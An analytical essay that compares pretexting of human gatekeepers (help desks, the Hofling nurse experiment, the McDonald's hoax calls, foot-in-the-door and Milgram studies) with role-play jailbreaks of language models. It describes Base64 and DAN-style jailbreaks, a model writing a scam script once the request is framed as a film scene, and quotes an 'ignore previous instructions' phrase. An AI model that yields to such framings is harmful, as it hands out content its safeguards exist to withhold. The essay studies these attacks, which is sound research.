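# How human gatekeepers are talked into saying yes, and what this says about role-play jailbreaks of AI models

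## Pretexts, refusals and equivalent requests

Social engineering means getting access by manipulating people rather than by breaking technical defences. Its targets are gatekeepers, the people or systems that decide whether to grant something restricted, such as a drug, password, licence or answer. Refusing is part of the job for help-desk agents, pharmacists, nurses, doctors and licensing clerks, but callers and visitors still talk them into saying yes with a false story, a title they don't hold or a series of small favours. Users talk language models out of refusals by methods that look much the same, and researchers and commentators have compared the two.

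In a typical help-desk case, a caller gives the name of a real employee, says he cannot get into his account and asks for a new password. The agent skips the identity check and resets the password, as the bleach maker Clorox alleges its contractor's agents did in 2023.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a language model. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, refused a direct request for a script that would trick people into giving away personal information. When the user asked for the script as a scene in a film, a version of the same model wrote the swindler's dialogue, despite extra training against such attacks.

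People compare role-play jailbreaks of AI models to pretexts used on human gatekeepers because in both cases the gatekeeper granted a forbidden request after being given a story that nobody had checked.

The help-desk caller used a pretext, a false identity or story that makes a restricted request look legitimate. American law treats pretexting mainly as a privacy matter. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 forbids getting a bank customer's records by false statements. In 2006, investigators working for Hewlett-Packard to find the source of boardroom leaks posed as the company's directors and as journalists to get their telephone records. Later that year, Congress passed the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act, which made it a federal crime to get telephone records this way.

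A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A role-play jailbreak wraps the refused request in a character, a scene or a claimed role. Some role-play jailbreaks are also pretexts, such as when a user falsely claims to be a nurse, but asking the model to play a pirate involves no lie.

### The human standard and its origin

People who make the comparison usually assume that a sensible person would see that the request had not changed and would keep refusing. This assumption comes from research on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by altering it so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and the usual definition refers to human judgment. *Towards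 Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) defines them as inputs altered so that the network's label changes, although a human would still put the picture in the same class.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, wrote the idea down formally. Let D(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an input x, and let o(x) be the label that an "oracle" gives, for instance a human decision-maker. An altered input x* then fools the classifier when

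D(x*) ≠ D(x), while o(x*) = o(x).

They call an alteration semantic if it changes the oracle's label, and a nuisance if it doesn't. A classifier can react too much, by changing its label after a nuisance alteration, or too little, by keeping its label after a semantic one. Most of their paper is about the second fault. A pharmacist who refuses everybody never falls for a pretext, but does the job badly because patients with valid prescriptions are refused too.

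In practice the oracle, or "what a human would say", is a vote among several people, even for pictures of handwritten digits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) used several people to label each altered picture and counted it as a new class if more than 70% of them agreed on a new label.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call this definition a common misunderstanding. They define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. If "mistake" meant departing from human judgement, nobody could make an adversarial example for humans, which is what they wanted to do. They altered pictures to mislead a set of ten image classifiers, showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, and found that the alterations influenced what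 people reported seeing. But they still scored the answers against the labels that humans had given the unaltered pictures, and they kept the alterations small enough not to change the answer of a viewer with unlimited time. The study therefore judged people in a hurry, as help-desk agents with callers waiting usually are, by the standard of people with time to look.

The same logical point applies to human gatekeepers. If two requests counted as equivalent only when people reacted to them the same way, people would treat equivalent requests alike by definition, and no experiment could test whether they do.

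Jailbreak research adopted the pattern of pairing a refused input with an altered one. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) start from a prompt P for something the model's developers trained it to avoid, and define an attack as a modified prompt P′ intended to get an answer to P. They distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial images, which cause errors, because a jailbreak draws out something the model can do but its developers have tried to suppress.

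Wei and colleagues' explanation has two parts. The first is mismatched generalisation. Developers pretrain a model on a wide variety of text but give it safety training on a much narrower set, so the model can follow requests in forms that the safety training never covered. Their clearest example was a request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of spring 2023, answered the encoded request but refused the same request in plain English. The second part is competing objectives, where a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. Wei and colleagues put the widely shared "DAN" prompt in this category because it gives the model so many directions for playing a character, which suggests that unfamiliar form does not fully explain why role play works.

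Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues tried. The models they tested are long out of date, and so is that figure, but the explanation has lasted. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes it as a prominent hypothesis, and adds that why safeguards fail is not yet well enough understood.

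Wei and colleagues' definition of an attack does not mention what a person would have done, though later work comes closer to doing so. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe a model that refuses a plain request for help building a bomb but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction on the subject. They class the fictional frame as an "irrelevant cue" and train models to answer the "wrapped" prompt as they would have answered the "clean" one. Han and colleagues likewise call jailbreaking a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays the same and only the surface of the prompt changes. Both teams ran their experiments only on models, and their method starts from the assumption that the wrapper is irrelevant and that a competent judge would ignore it.

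In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people". (Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking; the attacker usually hides instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model reads.) They imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, they write. But this is about the crudest attack one could try on a person, so it is weak evidence of how people fare against good ones. They also acknowledge that people are fooled all the time, and mention a telephone impostor who persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their staff, but they give no rates for people or models. In his blog post *Jailbreaking Humans vs Jailbreaking LLMs*, Thacker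 (2023) similarly finds it strange that models fall for tricks that are obvious to humans, but ends by conceding that people still get scammed every day.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker whose employer expects customers to mislead him now and then, and so limits the refunds he can pay out. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading, since scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits the way language models are built. That is a fair objection to treating the causes as the same, but it doesn't rule out comparing the behaviour, because two gatekeepers can give in to the same story for quite different reasons.

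### Equivalent requests and cues

Testing the assumption requires a definition of "the same request" that does not depend on how anyone reacts to it. Two requests are equivalent if they are for the same thing, would do the same harm if granted, and give the gatekeeper the same evidence about the requester.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. The password to an ordinary mailbox and the password to the payroll system are different things, even if the same stranger asks for both in the same words. Tablets that are harmless to an adult can be dangerous to a small child. And a call from an employee's registered number gives the help desk slightly more evidence of the caller's identity than a call from an unknown number, even if both callers want the same reset.

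The film scene meets the first two conditions if its dialogue would serve a real swindler as well as the plain script would. If the model writes a vague scene that no swindler could use, it doesn't meet them, and the model has arguably granted a different request. A count of successful jailbreaks can hide this difference. Wei and colleagues, for example, counted any on-topic answer as a success for the attacker and did not score its quality or accuracy.

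The condition about evidence needs more care, because most pretexts work on it. A cue is a feature of a request, such as a title, a reason or an earlier favour, that may change the answer. How much evidence a cue carries depends on who produces it, and a ratio expresses this:

L = P(cue | honest requester) / P(cue | impostor).

If L is 1, honest requesters and impostors produce the cue equally often, so it doesn't help a gatekeeper tell them apart. The further L is above 1, the more the cue should raise the gatekeeper's confidence that the requester is honest.

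Some cues are evidence on their own. A call-back checks a requester's identity through a separate channel the requester does not control, such as the phone number listed in the staff directory. Employees pass this check easily and impostors mostly fail it, so L is large.

Other cues, such as "I am the patient's doctor", would be highly relevant if they were true. But an impostor who has done any preparation will make this claim as readily as a doctor would, so L stays close to 1 until the gatekeeper checks it. L is perhaps not exactly 1, since some impostors get the jargon wrong and some would not dare to make the claim. Two requests that differ only in an unchecked claim are therefore nearly equivalent, but not strictly so. Whether a gatekeeper can reasonably give weight to such a claim depends on how often it is false and how much harm a mistake would do.

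Other cues carry no evidence whether true or not, so checking them would not help. Examples are a friendly tone and a reason that merely restates the request.

### The compliance gap

To find out whether a cue moves a gatekeeper, a researcher builds a matched pair, two versions of one request that differ in a single cue, and compares how often each version succeeds:

compliance gap = P(comply | version A) − P(comply | version B).

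If 40 of 100 clerks grant the version with a title and 25 of 100 grant the version without one, the gap is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Han and colleagues measure sycophancy, the tendency of models to adopt a user's stated opinion, in the same way. They take the probability that the model gives a particular wrong answer when the user has suggested it and subtract the probability that it gives that answer when the user has not.

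A gatekeeper who treats equivalent requests alike has a gap of zero, but so does one who grants everything, so reports should give both approval rates along with the gap. A group's gap can also be zero because the cue made some people say yes and others say no, and the effects cancelled out. If people were randomly assigned to hear one version or the other, a gap of 15 points means that the cue would change the answer of at least 15% of the group.

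Studies randomly assign people to hear one version of a request or the other, because the same person can rarely be tested on both. A pharmacist who has just refused a stranger will remember it when a second stranger makes the same request with a better story. The results therefore show a difference between groups, not how any one pharmacist would respond to each version. A researcher can test both versions on the same model in separate sessions, with no memory carried over.

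### The photocopier experiment

The best-known comparison of matched requests in social psychology comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Experimenters approached 120 adults who were about to put money in a copier at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, and asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information because everyone uses a copier to make copies. The rest heard the request with "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

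| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason | Gap, empty reason minus none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 | 33 points |
| Large | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 | 0 points |

The two versions in the last column are as close to equivalent as a field experiment is likely to get. Both ask for the same turn at the machine, make the other person wait equally long and reveal the same amount about the asker. For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference, while the real one seemed to help. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to small requests by habit, reacting to the familiar form of a favour with a reason attached, and start listening to the content when saying yes would inconvenience them more.

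The evidence for this explanation is weak because the samples are small. The 33-point gap is the difference between 9 people out of 15 and 14 out of 15. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, puts its standard error at 14 points, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from about 5 to about 60. With small and large favours pooled, the gap shrinks to 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The zero gap for large favours is no more certain. With 25 people in each group, a true gap of 20 points in either direction would not be surprising. The theory of habit depends on the difference between the gaps for small and large favours, and that difference is less than two standard errors from zero.

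Gelman found only one replication attempt, and it did not support the result. Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), ran three more studies at copying machines. In one, with 82 participants, people complied more often when told "because I feel really sick" than "because I don't want to wait", so they were paying attention to the content of the reason. The other two, with 42 and 96 participants, did not reproduce the original pattern. Folkes had changed the wording and some of the conditions, so these were partial replications. Langer and her colleagues replied that they had only ever claimed that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

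In the copier study, 19 of the 25 people who heard an empty reason for a large favour said no. Popular accounts greatly overstate the result. Gelman cites a business book that treats "because" as a magic word, and a passage in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people at the copier accepted almost any statement in the form of an explanation.

A person at a copier is also a gatekeeper only in a loose sense, with no duty to refuse and nothing to protect except a few minutes of their time. Another experiment in the 1978 paper was closer to office routine. Langer and colleagues collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that most were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only for its own return, to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten who got it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who got it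 signed or worded as a demand. This 30-point gap again comes from a very small sample, and it is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. The versions were not strictly equivalent either, because the usual house style is slight evidence that a memo comes from a colleague.

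## Nurses ordered by telephone to exceed a dose

Hospital nurses, unlike the people at the copier, have a duty to refuse some requests. The nurse who administers a drug is usually the last person who can stop a prescribing mistake. According to Statistics Canada, a key part of nurses' training is that they are responsible for giving the right drug in the right dose, even if the doctor wrote the wrong order. The profession expects them to question such orders and to double- and triple-check the drug, the dose and the patient's identity.

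The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested how nurses responded when an unknown doctor telephoned with an order they ought to refuse, and published the results in 1966 as *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*. According to Simply Psychology's review, *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on duty and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for Astroten, a drug the researchers had invented. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but Dr Smith ordered 20 mg for a patient. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he reached the ward in about ten minutes.

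The nurses had several reasons to refuse. The caller was a stranger, and they could not tell from his voice whether he was a doctor. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medicine on a telephone order, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the maximum on the label. Calling back and confirming that Dr Smith was a real psychiatrist would not have justified giving the drug, because the order would still have broken the rules and the dose would still have been too high.

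An observer hidden on the ward ended each trial when the nurse approached the patient with the medicine, began to contact another professional, or reached a ten-minute limit. The pills were sugar, and no patient received any. By the time the observer stepped in, 21 of the 22 nurses had begun to comply. Some of them might have changed their minds at the bedside, but the study could not record that.

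The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour of the call. Only one of the 22 had questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. About half of those who complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. Nobody had to persuade these nurses, because the order seemed routine and they did not check it against the label. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, so they trusted a stranger's word over the printed limit.

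The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone despite the rules, and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Dr Smith's unchecked claim to be a doctor was almost no evidence that he was one, but impostors who ring hospital wards to prescribe drugs are presumably very rare. A nurse who had taken many such orders from real doctors therefore had good reason to believe him, though this hardly excuses ignoring the label.

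### What other nurses said they would do

Hofling and colleagues also described the situation in writing to 12 graduate nurses and 21 student nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. All 21 students and 10 of the 12 graduates said they would refuse. According to JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, several of the researchers were also wrong about the outcome, as they had not expected many nurses to comply.

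This comparison is rough because most of the people who filled in the questionnaire were students, they worked in a different hospital, and nobody assigned nurses to the two groups at random. Leaving out the students barely changes the result, though. Of the graduates, 83% said they would refuse, while only 5% of the telephoned nurses actually refused.

A more serious difference is that people who read about the order on paper could presumably see that it exceeded the limit, whereas about ten of the 22 telephoned nurses didn't notice. But even if all of those nurses would have refused had they noticed, about ten others went ahead knowingly. At most two of the 33 people who answered the questionnaire expected to do the same.

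Later studies found similar results. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study in which Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults online to predict behaviour in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. The adults expected much less obedience than Milgram had found, and less from themselves than from other people. Telling half of them the true figure did not significantly change their predictions for themselves. Health students seem to overrate themselves too. When Violato and colleagues (2021) gave about 70 of them four written scenarios, more students than one would expect rated their peers as likely to behave worse than they themselves would.

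None of these studies compared what people predicted they would do with what the same people did. Hofling's team asked one group what they would do and telephoned another, Mazzocco's participants predicted the behaviour of people in a laboratory 60 years earlier, and the 2021 study measured no behaviour. The size of the gap for working nurses is therefore unknown, although all the evidence suggests that people overestimate how often they would refuse.

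This matters to anyone who asks people what they would refuse and treats the answers as a standard. From the questionnaire alone, Hofling's team would have concluded that 94% of nurses would refuse this order. The 31 nurses who said they would refuse were right about what a nurse ought to do. A survey is a reasonable way to find out what a profession thinks it should refuse, but a poor way to find out what its members do refuse when the order comes by telephone. The questionnaire also removed the time pressure, so its answers resemble the labels in Elsayed and colleagues' picture experiment, which came from people with time to look.

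The claim that a sensible person would have seen through a jailbreak is the same kind of prediction that the 31 nurses made, unless somebody has tried an equivalent request on people who did not know they were being tested. It may still be a fair statement of how a gatekeeper should respond.

### A familiar drug and colleagues to consult

Eleven years after Hofling's paper, Rank and Jacobson published *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders: A Failure to Replicate*. Like Hofling, they telephoned nurses and ordered an overdose, but they tried to make the situation more like everyday hospital work. Only two of the 18 nurses prepared to give the drug.

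| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor nobody knew | The name of a real doctor the nurses knew |
| Drug | Astroten, an invented drug | Valium, a familiar sedative |
| Colleagues | None available to ask | Nurses free to consult them |
| Nurses who began to comply | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Both samples are small, but chance does not plausibly explain a difference this large. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to almost 100% for Hofling's nurses, and from about 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's.

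Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects, and can talk to each other as they normally would, will not give an overdose merely because a doctor orders it. Of the later accounts, JoVE credits the chance to discuss the decision with others, while an earlier version of the Simply Psychology article emphasises knowledge of the drug, which gave nurses a reason they could give the doctor for refusing.

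Knowing the drug would help prevent both failures reported to Hofling's interviewers. The nurses could judge the Astroten dose only by the label, but a nurse who regularly gives Valium is likely to notice an excessive dose without studying the label, and will find it harder to assume that the doctor has a special reason for it.

Colleagues could also help because asking one interrupts the hurry, and a second nurse who has not heard the caller's voice may find the order easier to question. But having other people present is not enough. Delaloye and colleagues (2020) ran a simulated emergency in which 48 teams had to resuscitate a child, and an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug treatment. Half the teams followed the order. They were more likely to do so when team members challenged each other poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. This doesn't contradict Rank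 and Jacobson, because a doctor in the room is harder to defy than one on the telephone, but it does count against the idea that the presence of colleagues alone explains their result.

The doctor's familiar name is the hardest change to interpret. It might have made the order more credible, in which case the other two changes had to outweigh that effect, or less credible, if nurses knew the doctor well enough to find such a dose out of character.

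The two studies don't establish how much each change contributed. Rank and Jacobson's call differed from Hofling's in whether the nurses knew the doctor, whether they knew the drug, and whether they could consult colleagues. Those three factors allow eight versions of the call, and the studies tested only two. Any one of the changes could have caused the whole drop, or each could have caused part of it. The hospitals and the decade were different too. The 84-point difference is therefore not a compliance gap, which requires a matched pair. To measure the effect of familiarity with the drug alone, a researcher would have to tell some nurses to give Astroten and others to give Valium, while keeping the caller and the access to colleagues the same.

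Every nurse in Hofling's study received the same call, so the study does not show how many would have complied if the caller had claimed a lower rank or had not been in a hurry. The compliance rate reflects all the cues in the call together and does not establish that the title of doctor was the one that mattered.

### Who felt responsible

One of Hofling's nurses refused and two of Rank and Jacobson's complied, so the situation did not determine how every nurse responded. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, looked for what distinguishes nurses who comply from nurses who don't. They sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking each to recall the most recent time they had carried out or refused an order they thought inappropriate and potentially harmful to the patient.

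The nurses who had complied differed from those who had refused in whom they held responsible for the potential harm, but not significantly in their demographics or the circumstances of the incident. According to JoVE's summary, those who refused felt more personally responsible. Krackow and Blass connected this with what Milgram called the agentic state, in which people see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for the consequences. Both groups saw doctors' power mainly as legitimate authority, so the nurses who refused do not seem to have rejected a doctor's right to give orders.

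The 1966 experiment does not show whether nurses obeyed because they held the doctor responsible. Dr Smith promised to sign for the drug himself, but Hofling's interviewers did not ask about responsibility. The nurses who noticed the overdose said they trusted the doctor's expertise, which is different from leaving the blame with him.

The survey also relies on memory. A nurse who has carried out a harmful order has a motive to decide afterwards that the doctor was responsible, so that belief may be a result of obeying rather than the cause. The survey's finding that circumstances made no significant difference is also hard to reconcile with the two telephone experiments, where they seem to have made an enormous difference. Perhaps the questionnaire did not cover the circumstances that Rank and Jacobson changed, or the incidents nurses remembered were too varied to show a pattern.

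### Hospital culture and the ethics of the test

Hofling's nurses worked in American hospitals of the 1960s, where a nurse who defied doctors could expect a difficult working life. *Nurses and subordination*, a historical study of the use of aversion therapy, gives an idea of how much deference hospitals once demanded. Most of the 15 former mental nurses interviewed for the study had seen it as their role to carry out orders without question. One recalled, "I didn't ask why – I just did it."

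Some of this pressure has lasted. *Survey examines intimidation by prescribers* (Robeznieks, 2004) reported on a survey of more than 2,000 health workers by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. In the survey, 69% said that at least once a year they had questioned an order and a doctor had replied "Just give what I ordered", and almost half said that intimidation had changed how they handled their concerns. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages could be too high for the profession as a whole. *It Is Difficult to Always Be an Antagonist* reports that nurses in Canada are generally expected to defer to doctors and risk their careers if they resist. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, an interview study, found that nurses carried out urgent orders without rechecking them and handled telephone orders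 inconsistently.

Hospitals have added checks since Hofling's study. Many orders now go through a computer and a pharmacist, and read-back rules require the nurse to repeat a spoken order to the caller, so the 95% figure is not a reliable estimate for nurses today.

Repeating the experiment directly would be hard to justify. Hofling's team deceived the nurses and did not ask for their consent, and some of them were distressed. They also had to live with knowing they had been ready to give a patient a double dose. The harmless pills, the observer and the prompt interviews protected patients and limited the damage, but according to Simply Psychology, a modern ethics committee would be unlikely to approve the design without strict conditions. Its review found no direct field replication in recent years.

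Researchers now rely mostly on surveys and simulations. In one simulation, by Violato and colleagues (2022), 59 student paramedics and respiratory therapists watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist fail repeatedly to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin, and 38 of them challenged him directly. The students were deciding whether to speak up about someone else's mistake, though, rather than whether to carry out an order. They also knew that no patient would be hurt if they kept quiet.

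## Restaurant managers led step by step by a false police officer

Between 1994 and 2004, a man who claimed to be a police officer telephoned managers of restaurants and shops, mostly in small American towns. He made a series of requests, sometimes for hours, whereas Hofling's nurses received a single order and had ten minutes to act on it. He usually accused a young employee of theft and asked the manager to help with the investigation. Managers detained and strip-searched staff on his instructions, and some of the calls led to sexual assaults.

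WHAS11, a Louisville television station, reports that detectives attributed at least 70 such searches to the caller, in as many as 30 states. In *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn*, the Kentucky Court of Appeals (Acree, 2009) put the number at more than 30 at McDonald's restaurants alone. Both figures count only the calls that worked. Nobody knows how many managers hung up, so the compliance rate is unknown, and most of the calls may have failed. The court treated the calls as the work of one man, although no jury has established who he was.

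### The call to Mount Washington

On 9 April 2004 the caller reached Donna Summers, an assistant manager at the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. He said he was investigating the theft of a purse and described a suspect. Summers thought the description fitted Louise Ogborn, an 18-year-old who had just finished one shift and agreed to work another. The call lasted more than three hours, and the demands came in roughly this order:

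| Demand | Person asked | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the employee who fits the description and bring her to the office | Summers | Complied |
| Search her there, as an alternative to arrest and a search at the police station | Summers | Complied |
| Remove her clothes and telephone from the room | Summers | Complied |
| Guard her | Jason Bradley, a cook | Refused after several minutes |
| Send for her own fiancé and leave Ogborn with him | Summers | Complied |
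| Humiliate Ogborn and finally assault her sexually | Walter Nix, the fiancé | Complied, over nearly two hours |
| Guard her after Nix had left | Thomas Simms, a maintenance man | Refused |

The opening demands were close to what a real officer might ask for. The offer of a search in the office even sounded kind, because it would spare the suspect an arrest. Each demand then created the need for the next. Once the suspect was undressed, someone had to guard her, and the manager had a restaurant to run, so someone else had to do it. Summers did not learn until later that Nix had assaulted Ogborn, so no single person took every step from the description of a thief to the assault.

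Ogborn objected throughout, asked for her clothes and asked to leave. Calling the local police station at any point would have exposed the caller.

Investigators traced the caller's phone card to a Florida prison guard, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in October 2006, the Sun Journal reported. According to WHAS11, prosecutors had no recording of the caller's voice and no witness who saw the guard make the call. Nix pleaded guilty to sexual abuse and other crimes and received five years in prison. McDonald's fired Summers, who entered an Alford plea to a misdemeanour, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt.

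Ogborn and Summers both made claims against McDonald's. In 2007 a jury awarded Ogborn about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. It awarded Summers $100,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages because the company had failed to warn her about the hoax. The appeal court upheld Ogborn's award but cut Summers's punitive damages to $400,000, according to the ABA Journal's *Appeals Court OKs $5M in Punitives for Victim of Phone Hoax*. McDonald's settled the case in 2010 for an undisclosed sum (Horvitz & Levy, 2010).

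In ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, the company quotes a manual that forbids staff to search anyone and tells them that no real police force would ask them to. McDonald's also said it had warned managers about hoax calls several times before 2004. Acree found that the evidence supported the opposite conclusion, that management had consciously decided not to train or warn restaurant staff even though the company's lawyers had documented the earlier calls. The company still trained staff to cooperate with the police.

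The judgments of Summers's conduct are hard to reconcile. She was convicted of a crime and lost her job, but the civil jury did not find her negligent and compensated her as one of the caller's victims. Acree rejected McDonald's argument that the jury had therefore found that she treated Ogborn with ordinary care. These verdicts don't make clear what a reasonable manager would have done.

### The people who refused

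Bradley, the cook, had taken no part in the search. The caller told him to take away the apron Ogborn was covering herself with and describe her, but he refused. He told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, then went back to work without alerting anyone. The call went on for hours.

Simms also refused the caller's demands, and he and several other employees concluded that the man was a fraud. Press accounts add that Summers rang her own manager, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and found that the manager had been asleep. This was in effect a call-back check. In the court's slightly different account, the staff saw through the hoax before they rang the manager.

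Other calls also ended when someone new walked in. At a pizza restaurant in Blackfoot, Idaho, in 1999, a colleague walked in and confronted the caller, who hung up. A search at a Florida supermarket in 2003 stopped when another manager came into the office for some keys.

People who meet a deception late, without having taken the earlier steps, do not always see through it. At Mount Washington, four people became involved after the search had begun, and only Bradley and Simms refused. Kim Dockery, another assistant manager, gave Ogborn the apron and returned to her duties. Nix went further than anyone, but he was not a neutral newcomer, because his fiancée had told him that a police officer was on the line and the caller led him through his own series of steps. News reports also tend to mention whoever ended a call and leave out people who looked in and did nothing, so latecomers may appear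 to have refused more often than they did.

### Freedman and Fraser's two experiments

The expert witnesses in Ogborn's case agreed that the hoax worked because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. The order of the demands suggests another cause, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request is made first so that a larger one is more likely to be granted. The standard demonstration of the technique is Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966).

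In their first experiment, a caller from a consumers' group asked women in Palo Alto, California, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to go through the cupboards and list the household products. Three days earlier, the caller had asked some women to answer eight questions about soap. He had asked others only whether they would be willing to answer, and had just introduced himself to a third group. The rest had not heard from him before the large request.

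In the second experiment, an experimenter went door to door with the large request, which was to put a big, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. About two weeks earlier, a different person had asked most of the householders to display a tiny sign or sign a petition, either for safe driving or for keeping California beautiful.

| Experiment | Earlier contact | Granted the large request | Gap over no earlier contact |
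|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked to answer eight questions | 19 of 36 (53%) | 31 points |
| 1 | Asked only whether they would answer | 12 of 36 (33%) | 11 points |
| 1 | Heard the caller introduce himself | 10 of 36 (28%) | 6 points |
| 1 | None | 8 of 36 (22%) | |
| 2 | Small sign, safe driving | 19 of 25 (76%) | 59 points |
| 2 | Petition, safe driving | 11 of 23 (48%) | 31 points |
| 2 | Small sign, California's beauty | 10 of 21 (48%) | 31 points |
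| 2 | Petition, California's beauty | 9 of 19 (47%) | 31 points |
| 2 | None | 4 of 24 (17%) | |

Familiarity with the caller explains little of the first result, because women who had only heard him introduce himself were not much more likely to comply than women who had never heard of him. Women who only agreed to answer questions complied less often than women who were asked them. With 36 people in each group, though, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

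Popular accounts of the second experiment usually give only the 76% figure, the share of people who agreed to a large road-safety sign after being asked to display a small one. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a psychology blog post, asks whether the experiment illustrates foot-in-the-door at all. The doubt is reasonable, since a petition about the beauty of California is not a smaller version of a road-safety sign. Yet householders who had first been asked to sign that petition were also much more willing to accept the large sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favour come to see themselves as people who do this sort of thing.

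### The average effect in later studies

Later researchers mostly found smaller effects, as often happens when other people repeat small experiments with striking results. Beaman and colleagues reported in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) that nearly half the studies they reviewed showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. Their meta-analysis and later ones, by Dillard and colleagues in 1984 and by Pascual and Guéguen in 2005, put the average correlation between receiving the small request and granting the large one at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. If about half of all the people asked say yes, a correlation of that size means that the small request raises compliance by 10 to 20 percentage points. Freedman and Fraser's largest correlations were 0.32 in the first experiment and 0.59 in the second.

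The average also combines results from different conditions, and the differences matter for the hoax calls. Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, reviewed the studies in 1999 and found the technique more effective when people had carried out the small request than when they had only agreed to it. In an experiment published the same year, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger found that it backfired when the same person made the large request immediately after the small one, apparently because people felt they had done their share.

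The false policeman made every demand himself, each as soon as the manager had met the one before, which this experiment suggests he should have avoided. He also gave orders in the name of the law, whereas Freedman and Fraser's callers asked for favours. These differences make their experiments a poor guide to how much the early steps helped him.

### Milgram's thirty switches

Milgram's experiments are a closer match because the participants were under orders and took each step straight after the last. The participant sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps, and had to move up one switch each time the "learner" in the next room gave a wrong answer. The learner was an actor, and in the version Burger later copied, he first demanded to be let out at 150 volts.

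Of the 40 participants in that version, 33 went past 150 volts, and 26 of those went on to 450. Burger used this proportion, 79%, to get round the ethical objections that had stopped American researchers from repeating the experiment. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, he treated 150 volts almost as a point of no return. Stopping there let him spare people the worst of the stress and still estimate how many would have continued.

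In Burger's 2009 study, 28 of 40 participants (70%) were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. The 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is compatible with either no change since the 1960s or a fairly large fall.

Burger has called his study a partial replication, and Elms (2009), who had worked with Milgram as a student, questioned how far it replicated the original. Burger's participants never faced the later switches, where Milgram's participants heard screams and then silence. The claim that most of them would have continued is based on the behaviour of 33 men in the 1960s. Passing 150 volts may also have only separated the people who would have obeyed to the end from those who would not, without committing anyone to continue.

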